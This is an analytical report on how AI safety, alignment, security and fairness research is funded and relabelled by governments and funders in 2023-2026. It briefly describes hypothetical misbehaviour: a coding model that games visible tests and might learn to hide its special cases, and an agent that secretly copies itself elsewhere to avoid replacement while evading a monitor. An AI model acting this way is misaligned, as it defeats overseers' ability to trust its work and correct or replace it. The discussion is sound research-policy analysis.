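NSF has archived the programme, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists no successor. The nearest later programme is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in June 2026. The case for public money is similar. Alur and colleagues had argued that companies give safety a lower priority because they find it hard to make money from. DARPA (2026) says the problems AI Forge addresses are underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff.

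AI Forge's eligibility rules are quite different because the programme is about national security. NSF first described three areas: interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against a "thinking adversary". An applicant to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could not have proposed a project on securing a model against such an adversary. AI Forge's later *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds a fourth area, assurance. Its control problems include verifying that people can still steer an AI agent when their objectives change, and controlling AI systems that do research on their own. A researcher who studies misaligned goals could apply for more here than in 2023, if they can connect their work to a military or intelligence use.

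The procedure also favours different applicants. AI Forge accepts one abstract per university in each cycle, with a letter of endorsement from the administration, so a university with several interested groups must choose one. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. A governing council picks the winners after a "pitch day", and projects last 12 months, with a cap of $1.5 million in the first cycle. NSF's earlier programme allowed three or four years, which is closer to the length of a doctorate.

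### Programmes under the other names

The UK AI Security Institute issued the largest "alignment" call from a government body. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* announced a £15 million fund in July 2025, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute asked how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that threaten collective security, and how to stop systems that do attempt them. The second question is about control, which doesn't require the system to have good goals.

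Applicants didn't need a background in alignment. After a short first application, the institute gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent about four weeks helping the team refine its proposal and, for newcomers, turn their ideas into alignment research. A separate panel then judged the proposal, and the project's funders could each score it by their own criteria as well. The process gave the institute an influence on proposals that NSF's partners never had.

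Funding for the programme grew after its launch. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with support from other governments, charities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that took part, also mentions up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Applications have closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

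The UK AI Security Institute also offered smaller grants under the name "security". Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund for AI safety and security, with up to £200,000 per project for universities and non-profit organisations. The Alignment Project's usual maximum was £1 million, and companies could apply too. Alignment grants were probably larger because more funders had joined, not because of the name.

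The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funds research under the name "trustworthy" through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Its 2026 call offered up to $1 million per project in one tier and $1 million to over $5 million in another. The agenda behind the call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, uses misalignment as a "unifying lens". Its three aims are to understand misalignment, develop measurements and remedies that work outside the laboratory, and oversee systems more capable than their supervisors. None of these aims includes fairness or privacy, which were central to the older idea of trustworthy ML. The call also appeared on LessWrong, a forum used by alignment researchers, as *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*.

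Two years earlier, the same funder, Schmidt Sciences, had drafted *SAFE-AI* (2024), a programme with "safety" in its name that excluded much of this research. It was mainly about testing and evaluation, and it ruled out new methods for making AI safer and research on catastrophic risks, such as models that copy themselves or acquire resources. It also ruled out conventional formal verification, which NSF had welcomed a year earlier in its programme on "safe" systems. A verification project could therefore be eligible for one funder's safety programme but not another's, and an alignment project could do better under a programme named "trustworthy" than under one named "safety".

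NSF has a much older programme for security research, which began as Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. According to Wayne State University's *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation*, the new version (SaTC 2.0) added "privacy" to the name. NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* covers all of computer security, including attacks on AI systems, and its budget of $60 million a year is six times that of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The programme is still active, though it has paused education proposals, and NSF (2024) lists its next target date as January 25, 2027.

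SaTC 2.0 is almost the mirror image of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF excluded work against adversaries from the safety programme, and it advises researchers whose work involves no "malicious or deceptive threats" to consider programmes other than SaTC. The distinction that Lin and colleagues drew between accidents and attacks thus became an administrative boundary, with different application forms on each side. (NSF handled fairness separately again, in a programme with Amazon.)

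| Programme and name | Money | Subject | Who may apply | What applicants must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (safety) | $20 million over two years; up to $1.5 million per project | Learning systems whose safety researchers can specify and demonstrate | US universities and non-profit research organisations | A definition of safety, its assumptions and a validation plan; then annual and final reports |
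| The Alignment Project (alignment) | £15 million at launch, over £27 million awarded; usually up to £1 million per project | AI alignment and control | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Deliverables with a timeline; then milestone reports and a final evaluation |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (trustworthy) | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per project | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI | Universities, national laboratories, institutes and non-profits in any country | Concrete experiments, and an argument that any new test measures what it should |
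| SaTC 2.0 (security) | About $60 million a year; up to $1.2 million per research project | Security, privacy and resilience, particularly against malicious actors | US universities and non-profit research organisations | A specific risk or threat, results that generalise, and a plan for evaluation |

Britain's national funder, UK Research and Innovation, also supports a public programme called Responsible AI UK. It brings together researchers from computer science and other disciplines to study how people develop and use AI.

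### One project on reward hacking, five proposals

A hypothetical university laboratory wants to study reward hacking in a model that writes software. The laboratory rewards the model for passing tests, some of which the model can see. The model sometimes passes the visible tests by writing code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. The laboratory keeps other tests hidden to catch this.

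Let V be the share of tasks on which the model's code passes the visible tests, and H the share on which it also passes the hidden tests. The gap V − H is a rough measure of hacking. Early in training, V is 50% and H is 45%. Later, V is 95% and H is 60%, so the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 35. The laboratory wants to know when the gap opens and how to train a model without it.

For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the laboratory would have needed a precise claim, such as "this model games its tests on fewer than 1% of tasks". It could make that claim with 95% confidence after checking 299 independent tasks and finding no gaming, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. It would also have had to state its assumptions that the tasks resemble the ones the model will meet in use and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. The second assumption is harder to justify for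 a model that already games its tests.

NSF's rule on general performance would also have caused difficulty. A model that programs better can solve more tasks without cheating, so the gap might shrink simply because the model had improved. To show that its method did more than improve the model's programming, the laboratory could check whether the method still reduces hacking when the models compared solve the same number of tasks honestly.

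The Alignment Project would require fewer changes to the research. The laboratory could drop the 1% claim, but it would have to explain in at most 500 words why the problem matters for collective security. Cheating on programming tests is not dangerous in itself, so the laboratory would have to argue that the same fault could be dangerous in a more capable system. It would also have to say how developers or regulators could use the results, because the institute scores proposals on whether they are "actionable".

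Schmidt Sciences' agenda fits the topic best, because one of its priorities is "specification gaming", another term for reward hacking. Schmidt Sciences also asks how to distinguish gaming from error or confusion. The gap V − H can't distinguish them, because honest code may fail a hidden test if the model misunderstood the task. The laboratory would need a second measure, such as whether the code contains a special case for a visible test. Schmidt Sciences warns in its call that a proposal for a new test won't be competitive unless it argues that the test is valid, even when someone trains a model to do well on it. A model penalized for obvious special cases might learn to hide them. The laboratory would also have to say what people would learn if the project failed.

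The project currently has no attacker, so SaTC 2.0 is a poor match. The laboratory could add an attacker who puts badly written tests into public software so that models trained on it learn to produce insecure code. That would be a legitimate security project, but it would study poisoned training data and need new experiments. Alternatively, the laboratory could argue that a model that disguises its cheating is itself a "deceptive threat". Whether that works would depend on the programme officer and the reviewers.

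For a funding call on responsible AI, the laboratory would probably study the company that sells the model. It could ask who wrote the tests, whether anyone was responsible for noticing the gap, and what the company told customers who relied on the code. Besides training runs, the laboratory would need interviews and documents, and a colleague who knows how to use them.

### New work or new wording

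In this example, the laboratory could use the same core experiments for three of the proposals, with different measurements and arguments. The other two would require different research. These cases are harder to tell apart in real grants because outsiders usually see only a title and an abstract.

Project abstracts are poor evidence of whether a funding call changed what researchers planned to do. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* gives the abstract of one project from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and it repeats parts of the call almost word for word. One sentence differs mainly in changing "high-stakes" operating environments to "complex" ones. The applicants clearly knew how to describe their project in the funder's terms, but they may have planned the same research before they read the call.

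Applicants in other fields also change their wording to suit funders. Asian Scientist Magazine's *How Scientists Are ‘Hyping’ Their Research Proposals* (2024) describes research on applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which found that the growth of promotional language in applications may partly reflect similar language in NIH's own announcements. In climate science, a researcher at the University of Illinois told Government Executive (2026) that grants that are obviously about climate change get through if they avoid the phrase.

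Sharon Li's research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison fits several names. Li leads the NSF project on detecting unfamiliar data. Schmidt Sciences, which also funds Li, describes the research in a profile as "safe and reliable AI" and mentions "responsible" models that Li's team is trying to align with human needs. The Schmidt Sciences project is about formal guarantees of confidence in language models' answers. The two projects address different problems, but both concern what a model should do when it is unsure.

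The NSF project may also have changed direction. NSF's summary mentions only data outside the normal distribution, but by February 2025 *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) listed safety-aware learning for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as one of the project's three parts. The two-line summary could easily have left that part out. The original proposal would show whether it was included from the start.

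A funder may also simply find people who already do the research it wants, without changing their work or how they describe it. This seems the most likely explanation for most of the first 11 awards, since their methods came from established fields. The funding could still have let these researchers do more of the same work, or brought them together with people who study language models, as the 2025 workshop did.

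Someone could separate these explanations by comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with researchers who narrowly missed one. If a panel ranked 40 proposals and NSF funded the top 11, for example, the people ranked 12th to 20th would have wanted the same money and described their work in much the same way. If the winners' later papers moved further towards safety problems than the other group's, the grant probably changed the work. If both groups moved equally, something else was responsible, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. If neither moved, the grant paid for research that was already under way. Eleven awards are too few for a reliable answer, so the study would have to pool several programmes. It would also need NSF's help, because reviews are confidential.

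The comparison should examine the research itself rather than count words such as "safety". A study of diversity language in NIH grants, summarised by BMJ Group (2025), recommended that future research use methods that capture meaning and can pick out subtopics. For safety grants, the methods sections, experiments and reference lists would be more informative than the abstracts. A control laboratory that adds "safety" to every introduction but keeps proving the same theorem about drones has changed only how it describes its work. Starting to test whether a drone has learned the wrong goal would be a change in the research, even if the word "alignment" never appeared.

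## Governments' change of vocabulary in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which announced the Alignment Project that July. The US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. That spring NSF, which had run the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, cancelled more than 1,700 grants. Academics who depended on these bodies had to decide how to respond to a vocabulary they had not chosen.

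### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

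The announcement said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", yet in it Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, supported that reading when he said that it had focused on security from the start. But as eWeek points out, the government's stated goal when it launched the institute in November 2023 was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. The institute's official remit therefore narrowed, whatever its staff had been working on.

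Kyle gave more detail ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and another programme concerned AI assurance, which here meant making sure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Kyle also warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Risk from the models themselves was the original worry of existential safety researchers, and it does not fit the traditional meaning of "security" well because it needs no attacker.

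The Alignment Project is good evidence that Kyle meant this, because an institute that had abandoned work on misaligned systems would be unlikely to have raised money for outside research on them. The programme's emphasis on collective security still reflects the new name. The programme is also evidence only of what the institute pays other people to study, which may differ from what its own staff work on.

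The timing also suggests a political motive. The Munich speech came days after an international AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The British government didn't cite Vance's speech as a reason, and Kyle told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

### The American institute and its research partners

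The US government changed the wording of an agreement before it renamed the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit organisations to work with the institute. The consortium's founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists 17 kinds of expertise that members could contribute, including "AI Safety", "Trustworthy AI", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness". Alignment was not on the list, although NIST mentioned aligning AI with society's norms and values.

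In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent its partners a new agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the expected skills (reprinted in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*). NIST now asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed the development of tools for tracing the origin of digital content and labelling AI-generated content. One working group was to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

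The word "bias" remained, but its meaning changed. Smith (2025) notes that under the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs. The new term, "ideological bias", means a political slant, and a model without one could still discriminate.

The new language came from an executive order of January 2025, in which President Donald Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST's summary of the order lists human flourishing and economic competitiveness among its aims. Stella Biderman, the head of Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came more or less straight from the White House. Biderman wasn't surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan to survive. WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part in the changes,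 or whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work.

The report relied partly on an anonymous source, but later evidence supports it. In April, Whitford (2025) found in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The three terms are also missing from the list of skills NIST was publishing in October 2026.

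On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet much of CAISI's assigned work concerns national security. It was to test what AI systems can do, write voluntary standards with industry, assess foreign systems and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

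The new centre, CAISI, continued the old institute's work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but the position of alignment is less clear. According to WIRED, the old institute was also supposed to determine whether models could become deceptive and dangerous as they advanced. CAISI's tasks include a search for "covert, malicious behavior", but in connection with AI systems from America's adversaries. Testing whether an American chatbot conceals its aims would have to rely on a more general line about finding vulnerabilities in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad".

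The Department of Commerce also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". A tester can show that a model helps with hacking by letting it attack a practice network. Showing that a more capable successor would resist being switched off is much harder, because the successor doesn't exist yet. But the task list is only a plan, and staff who wanted to study deception could probably have presented some of that work as security testing.

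### Whether "security" protected the work or cut it down

The favourable reading of the two renamings is that officials gave up a word to keep the research. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took this view of the American change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describing it as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name and crediting support from both parties.

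The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* suggests that the word "safety" had become a liability because some people thought "AI safety" included matters such as emotional harm, which divide American politicians along party lines. If so, an institute that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons could protect that work by choosing a name not associated with the dispute. The breadth of "AI safety" had helped to make the term respectable, but it now gave politicians more to object to.

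Critics thought the new names reflected a real change in what governments wanted. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence, where weaknesses in the models could themselves endanger national security. This objection would apply even if the British institute had kept all its work on bias, because close ties to the military may make it harder for the institute to argue against military uses of AI.

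An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the American change also affects what researchers in other countries study. It questions whether the international network of AI safety institutes can continue if CAISI's job is to secure American dominance of standards.

The two readings are partly about different research. The favourable one is convincing for research on weapons and cyberattacks, which both governments kept. It also holds for alignment in Britain, where the evidence includes funding. It fails for fairness, though Kyle could at least name other British programmes that dealt with bias. In the United States, NIST removed fairness from its partners' agreement, and the Department of Commerce didn't say that anyone else would take it on.

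### NSF's priorities and the cancelled grants

NSF changed the rules for grants more directly. On April 18, 2025, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities, which NSF (2025) published with answers to researchers' questions. Projects whose impact was limited to subgroups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fit NSF's priorities. NSF said it had cancelled awards on subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice, and misinformation. It did not name algorithmic fairness or responsible AI.

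Some fairness research could still qualify for NSF funding. NSF allowed studies of people with a particular protected characteristic if the characteristic was intrinsic to the research question, the study did not aim to increase a group's participation in science, and it filled an important gap in knowledge. NSF's example was technology for people with disabilities. A study of why a medical model misses skin cancer on dark skin would seem to meet all three conditions. A general project on "equitable AI" would be less likely to qualify, because a programme officer might see it as DEI.

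According to Education Week (2025), NSF's leaders told staff to screen all new proposals for topics that might not match the agency's priorities. NSF could then return a proposal without completing its review, even if outside experts had already written their assessments. Researchers could not appeal to NSF if it cancelled their existing awards on these grounds. In such cases, the reviewers' discipline and understanding of the work made no difference.

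The Spokesman-Review reported more than 400 cancellations at an early stage, and the total rose quickly to over 1,700 in May, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Nearly 200 of these were part of a general termination of Harvard's grants, which had little to do with the subject of any one project. About 800 came from NSF's education directorate and nearly 300 from its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which leaves roughly 600 for all the others, including computer science. These totals do not list fairness or responsible AI projects separately, and such projects could be in any of several directorates.

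It is also unclear how NSF chose the awards. The New York Times (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz had drawn up a list of 3,483 "questionable projects". In February, NSF had reviewed awards that contained words related to DEI. Keyword searches are a poor way to find political content in machine learning research, because statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic error in an estimate, and "diversity" may describe a set of training images. This doesn't prove that NSF cancelled any grant through such a misunderstanding, but applicants would have had reason to worry.

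On June 23, 2025, a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction against some of the cancellations, covering University of California researchers whose awards NSF had ended by form letter. By the end of the month NSF had reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions, about one in fifteen of the cancellations AERA had counted. The order depended on where researchers worked and how NSF had notified them, so two people with nearly identical fairness projects could have had different outcomes. A preliminary injunction holds only while a case continues. NSF restored the original end dates without adding the weeks lost, though researchers could ask for an extension.

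### The terms in favour from July 2025

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, made the new preferences clearer. It instructed NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (as quoted by Brookings) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The plan also recommended investment in interpretability, control and robustness. NSF and DARPA opened AI Forge with the same three areas a year later.

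Alignment researchers could use all three terms: interpretability, control and robustness. Someone studying whether a model deceives its users, for example, could call the project interpretability or control, depending on the method. Fairness researchers could describe some of their work as robustness, but none of the terms covered their main subject, which includes questions such as what a lender owes to people its model has wrongly turned down.

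The word "responsible" remained in use, but with a different role. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, Trump takes credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption", where the word describes a way of using more AI. The companies that made "responsible AI" popular used the word similarly, but this usage does not require research on accountability.

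In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name as well, renaming it the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the consortium would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members, by then over 280 organisations, would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST restarted one of the consortium's six groups, on chemical and biological security. Another group has "Bias Effects" in its title and works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.

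Misinformation was therefore still a research topic at NIST less than a year after the White House told the agency to delete the word from its risk framework, though the research now aimed to protect analysts rather than the public. Content authentication also seems to have returned. WIRED reported its removal in 2025, but PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a brief summary of the official notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the consortium's focus areas.

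It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the members' research changed when the consortium was renamed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

In September 2026, Trump issued an executive order replacing the term "AI" itself with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal agencies. The order applied to the agencies' communications and documents, according to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). In response, NIST renamed its web page on AI and rewrote the consortium's list of expertise. The table compares the 2023 list with the one on NIST's application page in October 2026.

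| Change since 2023 | Kinds of expertise |
|---|---|
| Removed | AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
| Kept, with "super intelligence" for "AI" | Metrology (the science of measurement), governance, system design, system deployment, explainability and interpretability |
| Kept as it was | Data, testing and evaluation, workforce skills, psychometrics, economic analysis |

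The first list included three of this report's five names, or close variants, if "AI safety" counts as "ML safety". The second list dropped all three and added "security". Some removals probably matter less than they appear to. Red teaming is a standard way of finding security vulnerabilities, so a university group that attacks chatbots could still apply. A group that studies how loan officers use a model's advice would have more trouble, because human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods were both removed.

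Agencies have not followed the September order consistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some still wrote "AI". On its application form, NIST asks what "AI expertise" an organisation will bring. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary stopping to correct a reporter who says "AI" in a question about a nationwide halt to flights.

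Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people, but in American federal documents the word can now refer to a spam filter. Safety researchers who apply to NIST with a plan to measure the dangers of superintelligence will have to explain which meaning they intend.

### How academics responded

The best-documented case among AI academics is Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado. NSF cancelled Fiesler's grant for research on AI literacy more than a year early and gave no official explanation. Fiesler told The Spokesman-Review that this was the grant that had seemed "totally safe", and guessed that NSF cancelled it because the abstract contained the word "misinformation". Fiesler had no chance to rename anything before the cancellation.

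NSF's published questions include whether there is a list of words to avoid, which suggests that other researchers were also thinking about their wording. NSF answered that there was no list and told applicants to focus on scientific merit and broader benefits. That would not have reassured applicants who had heard about the February review. At NIST, universities had to accept new terms to stay in the consortium, whatever they called the work on their own campuses. One researcher who worked with the institute alleged to WIRED that many AI researchers had sought favor with Republicans to keep a say in discussions of AI safety.

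These are signs of pressure, but none is a documented case of an AI academic renaming a centre or retitling a proposal because of it. Even a renamed proposal could be hard to interpret, because the research itself might not have changed. Suppose the researchers in the chatbot study find that most of the 20 dangerous answers went to patients who wrote in imperfect English, and they want NSF to fund a follow-up. If they describe it as a study of unfair treatment of immigrants, a programme officer might see it as research for the benefit of one subgroup. It would probably pass as a study of robustness to unusual phrasing, even if they sent the chatbot the same 1,000 questions.

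The rest of the project might change. To study unfair treatment, the authors would need to recruit immigrants and find out how they ask about their symptoms. For a robustness paper, they could have software add grammatical errors to the existing questions, which is cheaper. But they might then fix the chatbot's response to errors that real patients seldom make.

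## Safety research and the robustness and security communities

In July 2025 the White House recommended investing in three subjects, including robustness, but safety researchers had relied on robustness for much longer. Most machine learning researchers already accepted it as a proper subject, so it was the easiest basis for an alliance between safety researchers and other researchers in the field.

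### An established subject

Modern robustness research grew largely out of two papers from 2014 and 2015 on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In the first, researchers altered photographs of a school bus and a white dog so slightly that a person would see no difference, and an image classifier labelled both "ostrich". Toner and Acharya (2022) report in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that work on the subject grew slowly at first, then rapidly from around 2017. By the time Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of safety problems in 2021, robustness had standard tests, a steady supply of papers that proposed defences or broke them, and well-known specialists, including Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the list.

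Robustness research fits under four of the five names. Robustness is one of the four problem areas in ML safety and a core property in trustworthy ML. In AI security it means resistance to attack, and in responsible AI it comes under principles such as Microsoft's "reliability and safety". Alignment is the exception, because a system can robustly pursue the wrong goal. AAAI nevertheless kept robustness on the list of topics when it renamed its track "AI Alignment".

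Authors could find suitable reviewers for robustness papers before conferences treated safety as a subject. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) compared the keywords that AAAI offered authors from 2019 to 2023. The list included "security" in 2019, but "robustness" first appeared in 2020 and "safety" in 2021. Someone with a safety paper in 2020 could have chosen "robustness" and reached reviewers who knew how to judge an experiment on attacks.

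Security researchers contributed methods for describing an attacker and testing a defence, while safety researchers contributed new targets to attack and defend, including the guardrails created when companies trained language models to refuse dangerous requests. But the two groups did not need the same results. Hendrycks and colleagues grouped attackers with extreme events because they wanted models that withstand both, whereas a security researcher can publish a successful attack whether or not it reveals anything about accidents.

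### Average harm and worst-case harm

A security study has to state who the attacker is and what they can do, because a defence that stops an outsider may not stop an insider. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large general-purpose models, distinguishes several levels of access. An outsider may only be able to talk to the robot or put objects in its path. Another attacker may know how its software is organised, and an insider may be able to read the model's weights and training data.

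Safety research also covers failures with no attacker, and this changes what researchers try to minimise. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the difference as one between average and worst cases. Let ℓ(x) be the harm that a model does when it receives the input x. For accidents, developers usually try to minimise the average

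E[ℓ(x)], with x drawn from D,

where D is the mix of inputs that the model meets in ordinary use. Against an attacker, they try to minimise

max ℓ(x), over all x in A,

where A is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce.

Suppose the developers of the chatbot in the earlier example retrain it, and dangerous answers to worried patients fall from 20 in 1,000 to 2. Average harm falls by about nine tenths, but the worst case may not change at all, because someone who knows one of the two questions that still get a dangerous answer can ask it as often as they like. Qi and colleagues make the same point about a failure that happens by accident once in a million times but that an attacker might be able to trigger every time.

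Security researchers often consider a defence discredited after a single successful adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Safety researchers can estimate how often a system fails from a large sample of ordinary cases, but past failures are a poor guide to what an attacker will try next.

### Where misuse belongs

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates them by the direction of the harm, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security doing the reverse.

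The two definitions usually agree. Under both, a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian in a downpour is a safety failure, and the theft of a model's weights is a security failure. Some failures involve both safety and security. If the car misses an obstacle because someone has put a deceptive sticker on it, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* calls the result a "security-induced safety failure", although the crash may look exactly like an accident.

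The same wording can express either a safety requirement or a security requirement. If a company forbids an AI agent to delete files, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) treats the rule as a safety requirement when the company is worried about mistakes and as a security requirement when it is worried about an intruder.

Misuse is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues sort it by cause, and count a trick that gets a chatbot past its filters as a security problem. Suppose instead that a chatbot writes a convincing false news story because someone asked it to. This is a security problem by intent, because the user means harm. Yet the user has not stolen, altered or disabled anything, and has exploited no weakness except that the chatbot complies with such requests. Under Khlaaf's definition it is a safety problem, because the harm goes from the system to the outside world. Lin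 and colleagues' summary for chatbots doesn't settle the case either, since it lists avoiding harmful instructions under safety and preventing deliberate misuse for disinformation under security.

The classification can determine which agency funds the research. NSF excluded work on adversaries from its safety programme, while Qi and colleagues point out that DARPA funded such work through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme. They also mention people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun and are neither attackers nor ordinary users.

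### A model that acts against its users

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's computers learns that the company plans to replace it and secretly copies itself to an outside server. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure, because they count misaligned goals and power-seeking as safety problems. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explicitly excludes such cases from security, which it defines as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself".

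But Lin and colleagues' warning that protection against accidents can fail against an attacker applies to the agent too. A monitor might catch 99% of harmful actions in a test where the mistakes are random, but an agent that knows what the monitor looks for can choose its actions from the other 1%. The company therefore needs to know how the monitor performs in the worst case. Intent-based definitions place this problem in safety, even though many of the methods for studying it come from security.

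Security researchers have also started to treat the problem as theirs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. One of the paper's four themes is the security of AI agents, including cases where the agent is the threat. The experts ranked research on how AI systems might attack the computers that host them fifth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing, and another co-founded one that sells tools for monitoring agents. They disclose these ties, and the experts did the ranking, but the testing company helped design the interviews.

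### Managing the two together

Qi et al. and Lin et al. both conclude that organisations should manage safety and security together. One reason is that each depends on the other. An attacker who gets past a content filter can cause the harm the filter was meant to prevent. Fixes for one can also harm the other. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and an explanation that helps developers find a fault may help an attacker find it too. A team responsible for only one of the two could easily miss the harm it does to the other.

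Qi and colleagues also worry that using a single word will leave some risks out. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these cover attacks, while officials who are used to separating safety from security write rules about accidents alone. Similarly, medical device manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Translation adds to the problem, because Chinese and Russian each have one word that covers both meanings. An institute with "security" in its name, as Britain's has had since 2025, could neglect accidents in the same way.

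Risks that are managed jointly can still be scored separately. Qi and colleagues want evaluators to measure performance both with and without an attacker, because a safeguard that prevents most accidental harm is worth having even if a determined person can defeat it. The chatbot study reports both the 20 dangerous answers and the 300.

### How much of safety research is robustness research

Toner and Acharya, who worked at CSET, started from a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by their citations. They took search terms from three overviews of safety research and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the terms and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then checked a random sample of papers from each and dropped the clusters in which less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant. The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197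 papers, less than 1% of AI research.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant to safety, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

The shares could be off by ten percentage points, and the study's appendix gives lower shares for two of the reward-learning clusters (56% and 59%). Reward learning is the closest of the three areas to alignment, but much of that work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users.

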